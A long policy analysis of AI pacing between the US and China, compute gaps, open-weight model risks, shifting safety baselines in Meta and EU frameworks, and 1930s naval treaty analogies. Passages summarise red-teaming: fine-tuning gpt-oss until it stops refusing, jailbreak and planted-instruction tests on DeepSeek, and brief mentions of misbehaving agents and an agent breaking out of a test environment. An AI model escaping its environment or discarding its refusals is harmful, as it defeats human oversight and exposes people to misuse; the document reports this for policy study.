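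That is roughly how Anthropic's lead scenario works. An agreement that requires every Chinese developer to join before anyone slows down would waste the first nine months.

### Nine times the computing power

The lag in months is measured from existing models. It may be a poor guide to the next stage if progress comes to depend on how many AI systems a company can run as researchers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues on these grounds that the United States can slow down without doing too much harm to its national security. Parrack, who works at the research organization Forethought, assumes that slowing down is a good idea for safety.

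Parrack has in mind measures such as a cap on laboratories' computing power for research, while they continue to sell their existing models. In this view, the main American advantage is a lead of several years in computing power, not a few months in research. Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese AI computing power at about 9 to 1, and Wang puts it at about 7 to 1.

The first part of the argument is that pacing might slow development little or not at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations about misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace could be as fast as a sprint if it avoided such setbacks. This is plausible but hard to check, since some of those failures might have happened at a slower pace too. A pacing agreement would also impose delays much like the forced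 pauses, so avoiding those pauses would save less time than it seems.

Slowing down would also give American companies time to protect their models. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy it overnight by stealing model weights, learning the secret algorithms or distilling the models. The companies are not on track to keep out a hostile state and would probably need help to do so.

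One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Its research is not 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that it would do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable models. The American laboratory could therefore give up much of its research computing and still keep pace.

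Those two numbers let us calculate how much it could give up. The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, so we assume that speed grows with the square root of research computing power. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research. If a Chinese laboratory spends that share and an American one cuts its own, the two compare as follows.

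| American share spent on capabilities research | Research computing, compared with the Chinese laboratory | Research speed, compared with the Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 64 percent | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 37 percent | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 18 percent | Equal | Equal |
| 15 percent | 0.8 times | 0.9 times |
| 5 percent | 0.3 times | 0.5 times |

On these assumptions, the American laboratory can cut its research computing by more than two-thirds before the Chinese one works faster. Larsen and Dean's cap of 15 percent puts the American laboratory's research computing slightly below that point, and it loses about a month of its lead each year. The 5 percent row corresponds to a stricter option. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and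 25 percent to safety work that they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. A Chinese laboratory would then work about twice as fast as the American one.

The square-root rule is a guess fitted to one pair of numbers, and the table leaves out theft and distillation. Still, the rule makes Parrack's claim more precise. The United States appears to give up little by slowing moderately but much more by nearly stopping, unless China also slows down.

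The final part of the argument is about using AI rather than building it. Even if research speed didn't matter and the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power, the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research. China then has 0.5 left for running its models and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. With Wang's ratio of 7 to 1, the United States would still have 13 times as much. Parrack argues that this is enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

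This answers the worry about military and economic power better than the worry about accidents, because a Chinese laboratory could still lose control of a model even if a rival runs nine times as many.

### What a single data center shows

Satellite images support the claim of a large gap in computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of the largest AI data centers in China. The site is in Inner Mongolia and belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

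They worked out how much power the computers could draw by counting and measuring the cooling units visible on and around the buildings, since nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. They left out the site's north zone, which has too little cooling for modern AI chips. The four remaining buildings had room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three appeared to be in operation, with signs such as vapor above a cooling tower and fans that had moved between exposures.

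Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger contains about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a common unit. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, or about 12 percent at the top of the range. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

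A comparison of two sites can't measure the gap between two countries, because a developer can spread its work over several data centers, and Cottier and Bye think two others in China may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Chip production is a broader measure, and it also suggests that China is behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the manufacturing methods it most needs.

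Chinese companies can also use foreign chips without importing them, so counting only the chips inside China underestimates their computing power. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed an estimate from the South China Morning Post that remote access to foreign data centers gives China the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026. That is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, or nearly that of Colossus 2. The figure could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

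### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack considers three objections to the argument from computing power. One is that China could pool its computing power while the United States could not. If four equal Chinese laboratories combined, they would have 4 units against the leading American laboratory's 3.5 and could do research slightly faster than it, even if it did not slow down. The United States as a whole would still have far more computing power, but its companies would have to share research to use it the same way, and the antitrust suit against four of them makes even discussing pacing risky. The government could arrange the sharing, but that would be a much larger intervention than a pacing law.

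Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. If the typical Chinese laboratory doubled its computing power, the American advantage would drop from 3.5 times to 1.75 in computing power and from about 1.9 times to 1.3 in speed. To stay level, the American laboratory would then have to keep about 37 percent of its computing power on capabilities research, up from 18 percent. The companies could watch for this in advance, because new chips take time to install and large data centers are visible from space.

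In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note from December 2026, Rhodium Group considers the U.S. government more likely to take a middle path on its chip and computing controls than to enforce them strictly or bargain them away in a deal with China. A pledge that relies on strict controls would therefore depend on a policy that its members do not set.

The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. If it noticed in time, it could recover by moving computing power back to research, which is quicker than building new data centers, and it would still have more copies of its models at work. Noticing is the hard part, because a Chinese developer can keep its best model secret, as American ones do, and published test scores would then misstate the gap. A pledge that ends when a rival catches up therefore needs a way to detect when that happens.

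### How the lag could shrink, or grow

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would be if the Americans slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that China produces with its own chips, people and data, and those that depend on the United States. The American-derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models in ordinary research. They single out distillation because its effect may be large and it is relatively easy to fix.

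A slowdown would affect these sources differently. If Oak stops training better models, Dogwood has nothing new to distill or steal. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would therefore slow China too. But Dogwood can keep learning from the models Oak has already released, and smuggled chips are just as useful as before, so the effect would take time to appear and would be only partial.

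Suppose half of Dogwood's progress came from Oak's new models, and that half stopped when Oak did. Dogwood would need 12 months instead of six to close a six-month gap, and 18 months instead of nine to close a nine-month gap. A one-year delay by Oak would pass the lead-time test if the lag were nine months, but end in a tie if it were six. Nobody knows whether the true share is half, but the share matters more to the argument than whether the lag today is six months or nine.

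If Oak delays a model's release rather than its training, outsiders cannot distill the finished model, but hackers can still steal it. A theft would cut Dogwood's lag to almost nothing, and then even a six-week delay would fail the test. Better security is therefore part of the case for pausing.

According to Parekh, the U.S. government and the American laboratories acted against chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and distillation at the same time in November 2026. That may be why recent estimates of the lag are higher. If the measures work, the forecast of 2.8 million rented chips is probably too high, since it was made in October, before they were introduced. If they fail, or if Washington gives them up in a deal, the earlier estimate of a three-to-six-month lag is the better guide.

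One proposal for domestic pacing shows how much a few months matter. Lifland and colleagues suggest that American companies might do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If Chinese developers are nine months behind and have no such rule, both sides would do research with about equally good models. If they are only six months behind, their research models would be about three months ahead of the American ones, and the American companies would depend on their larger supply of chips.

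### What Chinese developers have promised

The lead-time test does not depend on how careful a rival is. That matters for release clauses such as OpenAI's and for any future agreement that Chinese companies might join.

Some Chinese developers have made safety promises. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. DeepSeek did not sign, but in December 2024 it joined 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, in signing domestic commitments organized by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. These covered safety testing and openness about models, among other things.

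None of the twelve companies with published frontier safety frameworks as of December 2025 was Chinese. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, but it does not bind DeepSeek.

The best-known outside tests of DeepSeek found weak safeguards. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a U.S. government body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

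The center belongs to a government that competes with China, but its result is specific enough for others to repeat. The result's age is a bigger problem. DeepSeek has released new models since, and a refusal rate from 2025 cannot show whether they would trigger OpenAI's release clause.

### The Chinese view of a pause

Chinese commentators have mostly treated the September calls for a slowdown as a commercial move. The state-run newspaper Global Times published an investigation six days after Amodei's first essay. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, described the calls as an attempt to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could pay for stricter tests and audits more easily than newcomers, so the rules would slow competitors more than leaders.

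Global Times also pointed to Anthropic's conduct. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation of around $2 trillion and had agreed to buy huge amounts of computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over 10 years. It had not slowed its own work. That last criticism was fair in September but became much weaker in November, when Anthropic postponed its training run.

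The point about dominance is harder to dismiss. A Chinese official could believe Amodei's fear of AI is sincere and still see that his plan would keep China behind. China's Foreign Ministry gave no sign of accepting the plan. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development.

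But the Chinese objection applies mainly to the export controls and to any attempt to bring China under limits that others have written. It doesn't show that a slowdown is bad for China. If American companies slow down alone, Chinese developers gain time to catch up, which is what American critics of pacing complain about, so the two sets of critics can't both be right about that case.

### A deal that China could accept

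*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle, or hold back, China's AI development to encourage a deal that limits both sides. The United States would give up throttling in return for that deal, hence the subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

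As in most bargaining, China will accept a deal if it expects to do better with it than without it. A credible threat makes the alternative to a deal worse, and a real prospect of equality makes the deal better. If the United States only threatens, China may conclude that it will be held back either way and has nothing to gain by slowing down. If the United States only offers equality, China may prefer to wait and see whether it can catch up without a deal.

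In a post about how the world might look in 2028, Anthropic says it thinks successful talks with China on AI safety are more likely if the United States has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation than if Chinese companies have exploited loopholes and caught up. Goldstein and Salib also want the United States to negotiate from strength, but they expect it to give up something in return. An American government that had spent years building a lead would find that difficult, especially if its own officials had justified the lead as essential to the country's safety.

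Timing is also a problem, because the threat is strongest while China still depends on foreign chips and weakens as Huawei's chips improve. That gives China a reason to hold out and the United States a reason to settle early. If the controls are already as strict as the United States can make them, it has little left to threaten, though an offer to ease them could still be attractive.

### The September summit

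On September 24, 2026, Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House for their second summit of the year. They launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and planned its first meeting by November. The White House told reporters that the leaders had agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

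The most practical result was a channel for handling AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, described only an agreement to discuss a way for them to notify each other. The U.S. trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting.

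Neither Xi nor Trump accepted a limit on the pace of AI development. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. So Chinese developers remain outside every pacing arrangement that American companies have discussed, and China has made no promise that those companies could match.

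An incident channel could still help with the lead-time test. If a Chinese laboratory reported that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment, American companies would learn something about how capable its unreleased models were. But each country would decide what to report, and a developer close to catching up would have good reason not to report incidents.

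## Open-weight models: a rival that cannot be recalled

A careless company cannot change a model it has already published by improving its safeguards, signing a pledge or going out of business. Anyone with a copy can keep running it and train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

Suppose Dogwood publishes the weights of a capable model with weak safeguards in March and becomes very careful in June. If Oak's safety commitment compares Oak with Dogwood as a company, Oak has to raise its own safeguards in June. If the commitment compares Oak's model with whatever is available, the March model still counts, because Dogwood cannot recall it. It would count even if Dogwood had closed in May, leaving nobody to join a pacing agreement or answer a complaint.

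A small firm that isn't a frontier developer can also publish a rival model, by training a larger company's open-weight model on specialist data. The best model that anyone can download may therefore improve from year to year but never gets worse, so a developer that measures its own model against it faces an easier test as time passes.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests behind that decision. The OpenAI team objected that developers usually check how often the released version of a model refuses unsafe requests, even though an attacker can alter that version. So the team attacked the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, itself.

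They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities held up. They then trained it to be as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and training data that included laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a system to find hidden text.

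In biology, they compared the retrained model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that rarely refuses, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how about making biological weapons | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
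| Long answers about the stages of an attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Fixing experiments that experts had not put online | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The cybersecurity comparison included only o3, which matched or beat gpt-oss on every test. No model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Extra training barely helped, because most failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them.

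OpenAI drew two arguments for release from these results. The first was that even after the retraining, the model did not reach the High threshold in either field, according to the company's Safety Advisory Group. The second was about marginal risk. In the model card published with the release, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because existing ones already came close.

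The absolute argument is the stronger of the two, since it would hold even if no other open-weight model existed. Yet Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with other models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, reasoning that a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release. That reason is odd, because if OpenAI can't correct a mistake, it has at least as much cause to be strict about the absolute danger.

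The absolute argument also depends on a threshold that outsiders cannot check. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and noted that o3 was close to High. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and only the fourth, on protocol errors, kept it below High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not reveal them. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the six urgent ones, and only partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for High.

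METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own version. An open-weight release makes that possible, and OpenAI would have no control over it.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it was. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple.

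### How ten small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues warned about a weakness in the marginal-risk argument. A series of open-weight releases could bring the available models up to High or even Critical without any single release being a clear jump, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next (baseline drift).

Suppose a novice who uses the best downloadable model has a 5 percent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. Developers agree to publish a new model only if it raises that chance by no more than 2 percentage points. Ten developers then publish in turn, and each uses its full allowance.

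| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2nd | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3rd | 9% | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 5th | 13% | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10th | 23% | 25% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every release passes, but the novice's chance ends up five times what it was. In general, if the starting level is B and each release may add d, the level after n releases can reach B + nd. A limit on the total increase would prevent this. If the developers had agreed to add no more than 5 points to the original 5 percent, the third release would have failed.

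Measurement error can hide small improvements from one model to the next. Some of the margins of error in the gpt-oss study were several percentage points wide, so a model that is really 2 points better than its predecessor may look no different. The 3 to 5 points that separated gpt-oss from DeepSeek in SecureBio's tests also looked small. Ten improvements of 4 points would add up to 40 points, although a point on a biology test doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger.

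The drift can happen without bad faith, and nobody can reverse it. Companies that lower their safeguards because of each other can raise them again together, but neither the tenth developer in the table nor the publishers of the other nine models can withdraw those models. The remedies are to hold the baseline fixed, cap the total, or restrict which models can serve as a comparison.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

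Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, at first used a baseline that could shift as rivals released models, but has since largely stopped it from shifting. In its first framework, Meta (2025) promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model met the uniqueness test only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If Dogwood had already published a model that could do the same, Meta's would not meet the test, however poor the safeguards on either.

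Meta also considered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could yet bring about with existing tools and resources. Those tools would include other companies' models. Meta was to hold back a less dangerous model that still gave significant help toward such an outcome until it had reduced the risk. But Meta said its studies compared this help with what people could do using textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. By that measure, the tenth release in the table adds only 2 points, the same as the first.

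In April 2026, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard in version 2 of its framework, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model substantially contributes if it is a material factor in the outcome. Two models can both be material factors, so Dogwood's model no longer exempts Meta's. Meta also redefined "net new" to compare the outcome with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". If a novice without AI has a 2 percent chance of completing the task, the tenth release now counts as adding 23 percentage points.

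Meta kept the old test in part of the Critical tier, which covers models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if Meta deployed them and whose risk it cannot reduce. It also kept its description of the studies, in which the control group may use existing AI models. If Meta uses such studies to decide whether a model contributes substantially, the baseline could again move as the available models change.

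Meta also changed the labels for the consequences, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for Critical models and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for High models. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new version more rigorous, which is fair for the main standard. The softer labels change less than they seem to, because the 2025 text already let Meta continue once it had reduced the risk enough.

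Before an open-weight release, Meta now has to assume that attackers can retrain the model, and its safeguards must withstand them. After OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, it is hard to see how a model rated High could qualify if it relies on refusals. The question has become less pressing for Meta. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that the company launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, on April 8, the day after the new framework's date.

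### The EU's safe reference model

The European Union limits which models a developer can use for comparison. The rule is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains on its website. A signatory can skip some of the required work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

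- Its developer put it on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and reported to the EU's AI Office.
- The signatory has enough insight into it. This is automatic for the signatory's own models, and for others if it has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

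The new model must then score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests. It must not create a materially different route to harm or have any known feature that materially raises the risk. If it meets these conditions, the signatory does not have to arrange independent outside evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release.

The rule seems mainly useful for comparing a company's own models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and puts similar safeguards on a smaller model, it doesn't have to repeat all the work for that model.

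A competitor's dangerous model makes a developer's own model look better under a marginal-risk argument, but the EU rule does not allow it as a reference if there is good reason to think it is dangerous. An older open-weight model does not need a full assessment, and anyone can get its weights, but it can still fail this third condition. DeepSeek's R1-0528, for example, did poorly in U.S. government tests, which would be an obvious reason to reject it.

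The rule also limits drift. A model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed the full process, so it apparently cannot become the reference for the next model. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the assessment work it skipped. OpenAI's release clause, by contrast, sets no deadline for restoring safeguards.

There are two ways around this. First, signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a signatory could try to include a careless competitor's model in them, though it would have to justify the criteria to the AI Office. Second, the Code exempts a model from all its security requirements if at least one downloadable model is more capable, however dangerous that downloadable model is.

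The exemption makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But the Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A closed model could be weaker overall than the best open-weight model and still be better at designing a virus.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The gap had held steady through the first half of the year. In July, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the American frontier. OpenAI has since released Astra, and November estimates put Chinese laboratories six to nine months behind, so the gap may have widened again.

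Even if open-weight models trail closed ones by nine months, a closed model's refusals only delay a determined attacker unless the open-weight model that catches up has safeguards that last. The gap also determines how long the security requirements in the EU's Code apply. If the gap held steady at four months, a company that had the world's best model in January could stop meeting those requirements for it around May.

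The evidence on safeguards is discouraging. OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with a modest amount of extra training, and Wallace and colleagues note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many other open-weight models. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, since an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. More thorough filtering might work better.

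These results are from August 2025 and concern one family of models. Newer open-weight models may be harder to retrain, but their publishers would need to show this by attacking them as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach High capability if AI keeps advancing at a similar pace. Safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

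### When withholding a model protects nobody

The marginal-risk argument is the best defense of comparing a model with what is already available. If an attacker can download Dogwood's model instead, withholding Oak's protects nobody. It may even do harm by keeping Oak's model from people who would use it to find and fix security flaws.

This argument is sound for the misuse of a specific ability if the two models are substitutes, but test scores alone don't establish that. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar scores may differ in how often they make things up, or in how easily people can retrain or run them.

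The argument is weaker if the other model is closed. An attacker may trick a closed model into helping, but its developer can fix the weakness or ban the user, which isn't possible once a model's weights are published. So o3 was a useful comparison for judging how capable gpt-oss was, but it did not already make gpt-oss's abilities freely available.

For fraud, the number of attacks matters as well as whether they are possible. A second model that is cheaper or works in more languages can bring in new criminals even if the first could write the same messages. The argument still fails for loss of control, which Meta thinks may be about as likely with a model used only inside a company as with a published one.

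A developer may also argue that a competitor will publish something similar soon. If so, withholding a model protects people only until then. A four-month delay could be enough to repair a lot of software, but it would not be enough to prepare for a new virus, since Amodei estimates that defending against one takes years even in the best case.

### The July 2026 open letter

Kimi K3 made open-weight models an urgent policy question in Washington, where some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. On July 24, technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft organized the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia and Meta were among the early signatories, and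 Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend although they sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed.

The signatories argue that open-weight models make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that open-weight models help safety, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outside researchers can find flaws in an open-weight model that a closed company might miss or hide. The gpt-oss study gives some support to the point about outside researchers, because its method works on any open-weight model but not on a competitor's closed model.

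The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". That policy would be reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after someone demonstrates the harm.

OpenAI's signature is a little awkward because a dangerous enough open-weight model could trigger the release clause in OpenAI's own framework. The two positions are compatible as long as most open-weight models stay below the framework's High threshold, which may not last if AI keeps improving.

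Anthropic did not sign. Critics accused it of wanting to protect its closed models from competition, and Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" for a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought a ban on American businesses using them would not stop criminals, who probably operate outside legitimate American businesses. But he disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as the most worrying exception.

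Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in both China and the United States. This would suit open-weight models better than waiting for demonstrated harms, but he did not specify what the tests should compare a model with. Testing each model's danger against a fixed limit would hold the tenth release in a series to the same standard as the first, whereas testing only what each adds to the models already available could let all ten pass, even if the last exceeded that limit.

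## Two older agreements that made limits depend on outsiders

Governments wrote release clauses and matching clauses long before AI companies did, and two of their agreements were tested in practice. The London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 limited warships, but members could exceed the limits if a navy outside the treaty became too threatening. Before the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent, or by 30 percent if enough other countries did their share.

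### The escalator clause of 1930

Five powers signed the 1930 treaty, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not because they could not settle their differences. Britain expected their rivalry to threaten it in the Mediterranean, so the three powers that accepted the limits added a clause that could release them, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936).

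This was Article 21, known as the escalator clause. Its text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Any of the three could exceed its limits if, in its own opinion, new warships built by an outside power materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which types of ship, and why, but did not need their consent. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same types, even if the outsider was no threat to them.

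Britain announced in July 1936 that it would use the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap. European navies outside the limits had started or planned more than 70 submarines, and Britain was short of destroyers to fight them. The United States and Japan responded within two months, according to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Old Naval Vessels* (1936).

| Power | Destroyer limit | Increase it could claim | What it decided to keep |
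|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 150,000 tons | Its own judgment | 40,000 tons of destroyers |
| United States | 150,000 tons | 40,000 tons | 40,000 tons of destroyers |
| Japan | 105,500 tons | About 28,000 tons | 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines |

Britain's increase was 26.7 percent of its limit, and the same share of Japan's limit is about 28,000 tons. But Japan had too few old destroyers to use its whole allowance and wanted to make up the difference with submarines. The proportionate right covered only the type of ship that Britain had named, so the United States suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 on its own account. According to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, American officials accepted that Japan was "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, as long as it used the article.

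The Herald doubted that the Americans and Japanese were really responding to Britain's destroyers, and thought they were worried about each other. European submarines had given the two Pacific rivals a legal reason to keep more warships.

Britain also began to read the condition more loosely. In December 1936, it prepared to use Article 21 again to keep five old cruisers. Hansard (1936), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that the navy minister, Samuel Hoare, justified this by the worsening international situation, although the article referred to new ships built by outsiders. The United States did not object. The practical effect was small because the limits expired at the end of that month, but in half a year Britain's justification had changed from a count of submarines to a general sense of danger.

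### Japan refuses the 14-inch gun

Japan walked out of talks on a new naval treaty because Britain and the United States would not accept a Japanese navy as large as theirs. Britain, the United States and France signed the treaty without Japan on March 25, 1936. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, no battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches in caliber. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty failed to agree to the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937. Those parties included Japan and Italy, which had not signed the new treaty.

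By early 1937, Japan was the only holdout. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, reported that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had agreed to a 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships. He added that Britain would ask Japan whether it wanted to be the only one opposed. Japan declined the limit on March 27 (Hansard, 1937), and the maximum became 16 inches for everyone. A 16-inch shell weighs about 50% more than a 14-inch shell of the same shape.

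The deadline also penalized Britain, the most cooperative party. In a 2018 article for Navy General Board, the historian Matthew Wright explains that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan had answered. So it built five battleships with 14-inch guns to comply with a limit that never took effect. The United States, whose schedule was later, could switch to 16-inch guns. It first asked all the Washington powers once more whether they would keep to 14-inch guns, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*.

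### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

Battleship tonnage came under a new escalator clause, Article 25, rather than an automatic fallback. The clause applied if an outside power authorized, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits. A member that wanted to respond had to state exactly how far it would depart from the limits and why. The members would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, all members were free to exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. Article 25 dropped the 1930 rule that limited others to a proportionate increase.

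Article 25 set a more objective test than Article 21, because it required an actual oversized ship, but this made it harder to apply to a country that kept its shipyards secret. In February 1938, after persistent reports that Japan was building such ships, Britain, France and the United States asked it for explicit assurances. Hansard (1938) records their warning that, without these assurances, they would "resume their liberty of action". Japan refused a week later. According to Papers Past's *Naval Building*, Japan said it was illogical to infer from its silence that it was building oversized ships. It also complained that the three powers were holding it to a treaty it had not signed, and offered to discuss limits on the total size of navies first.

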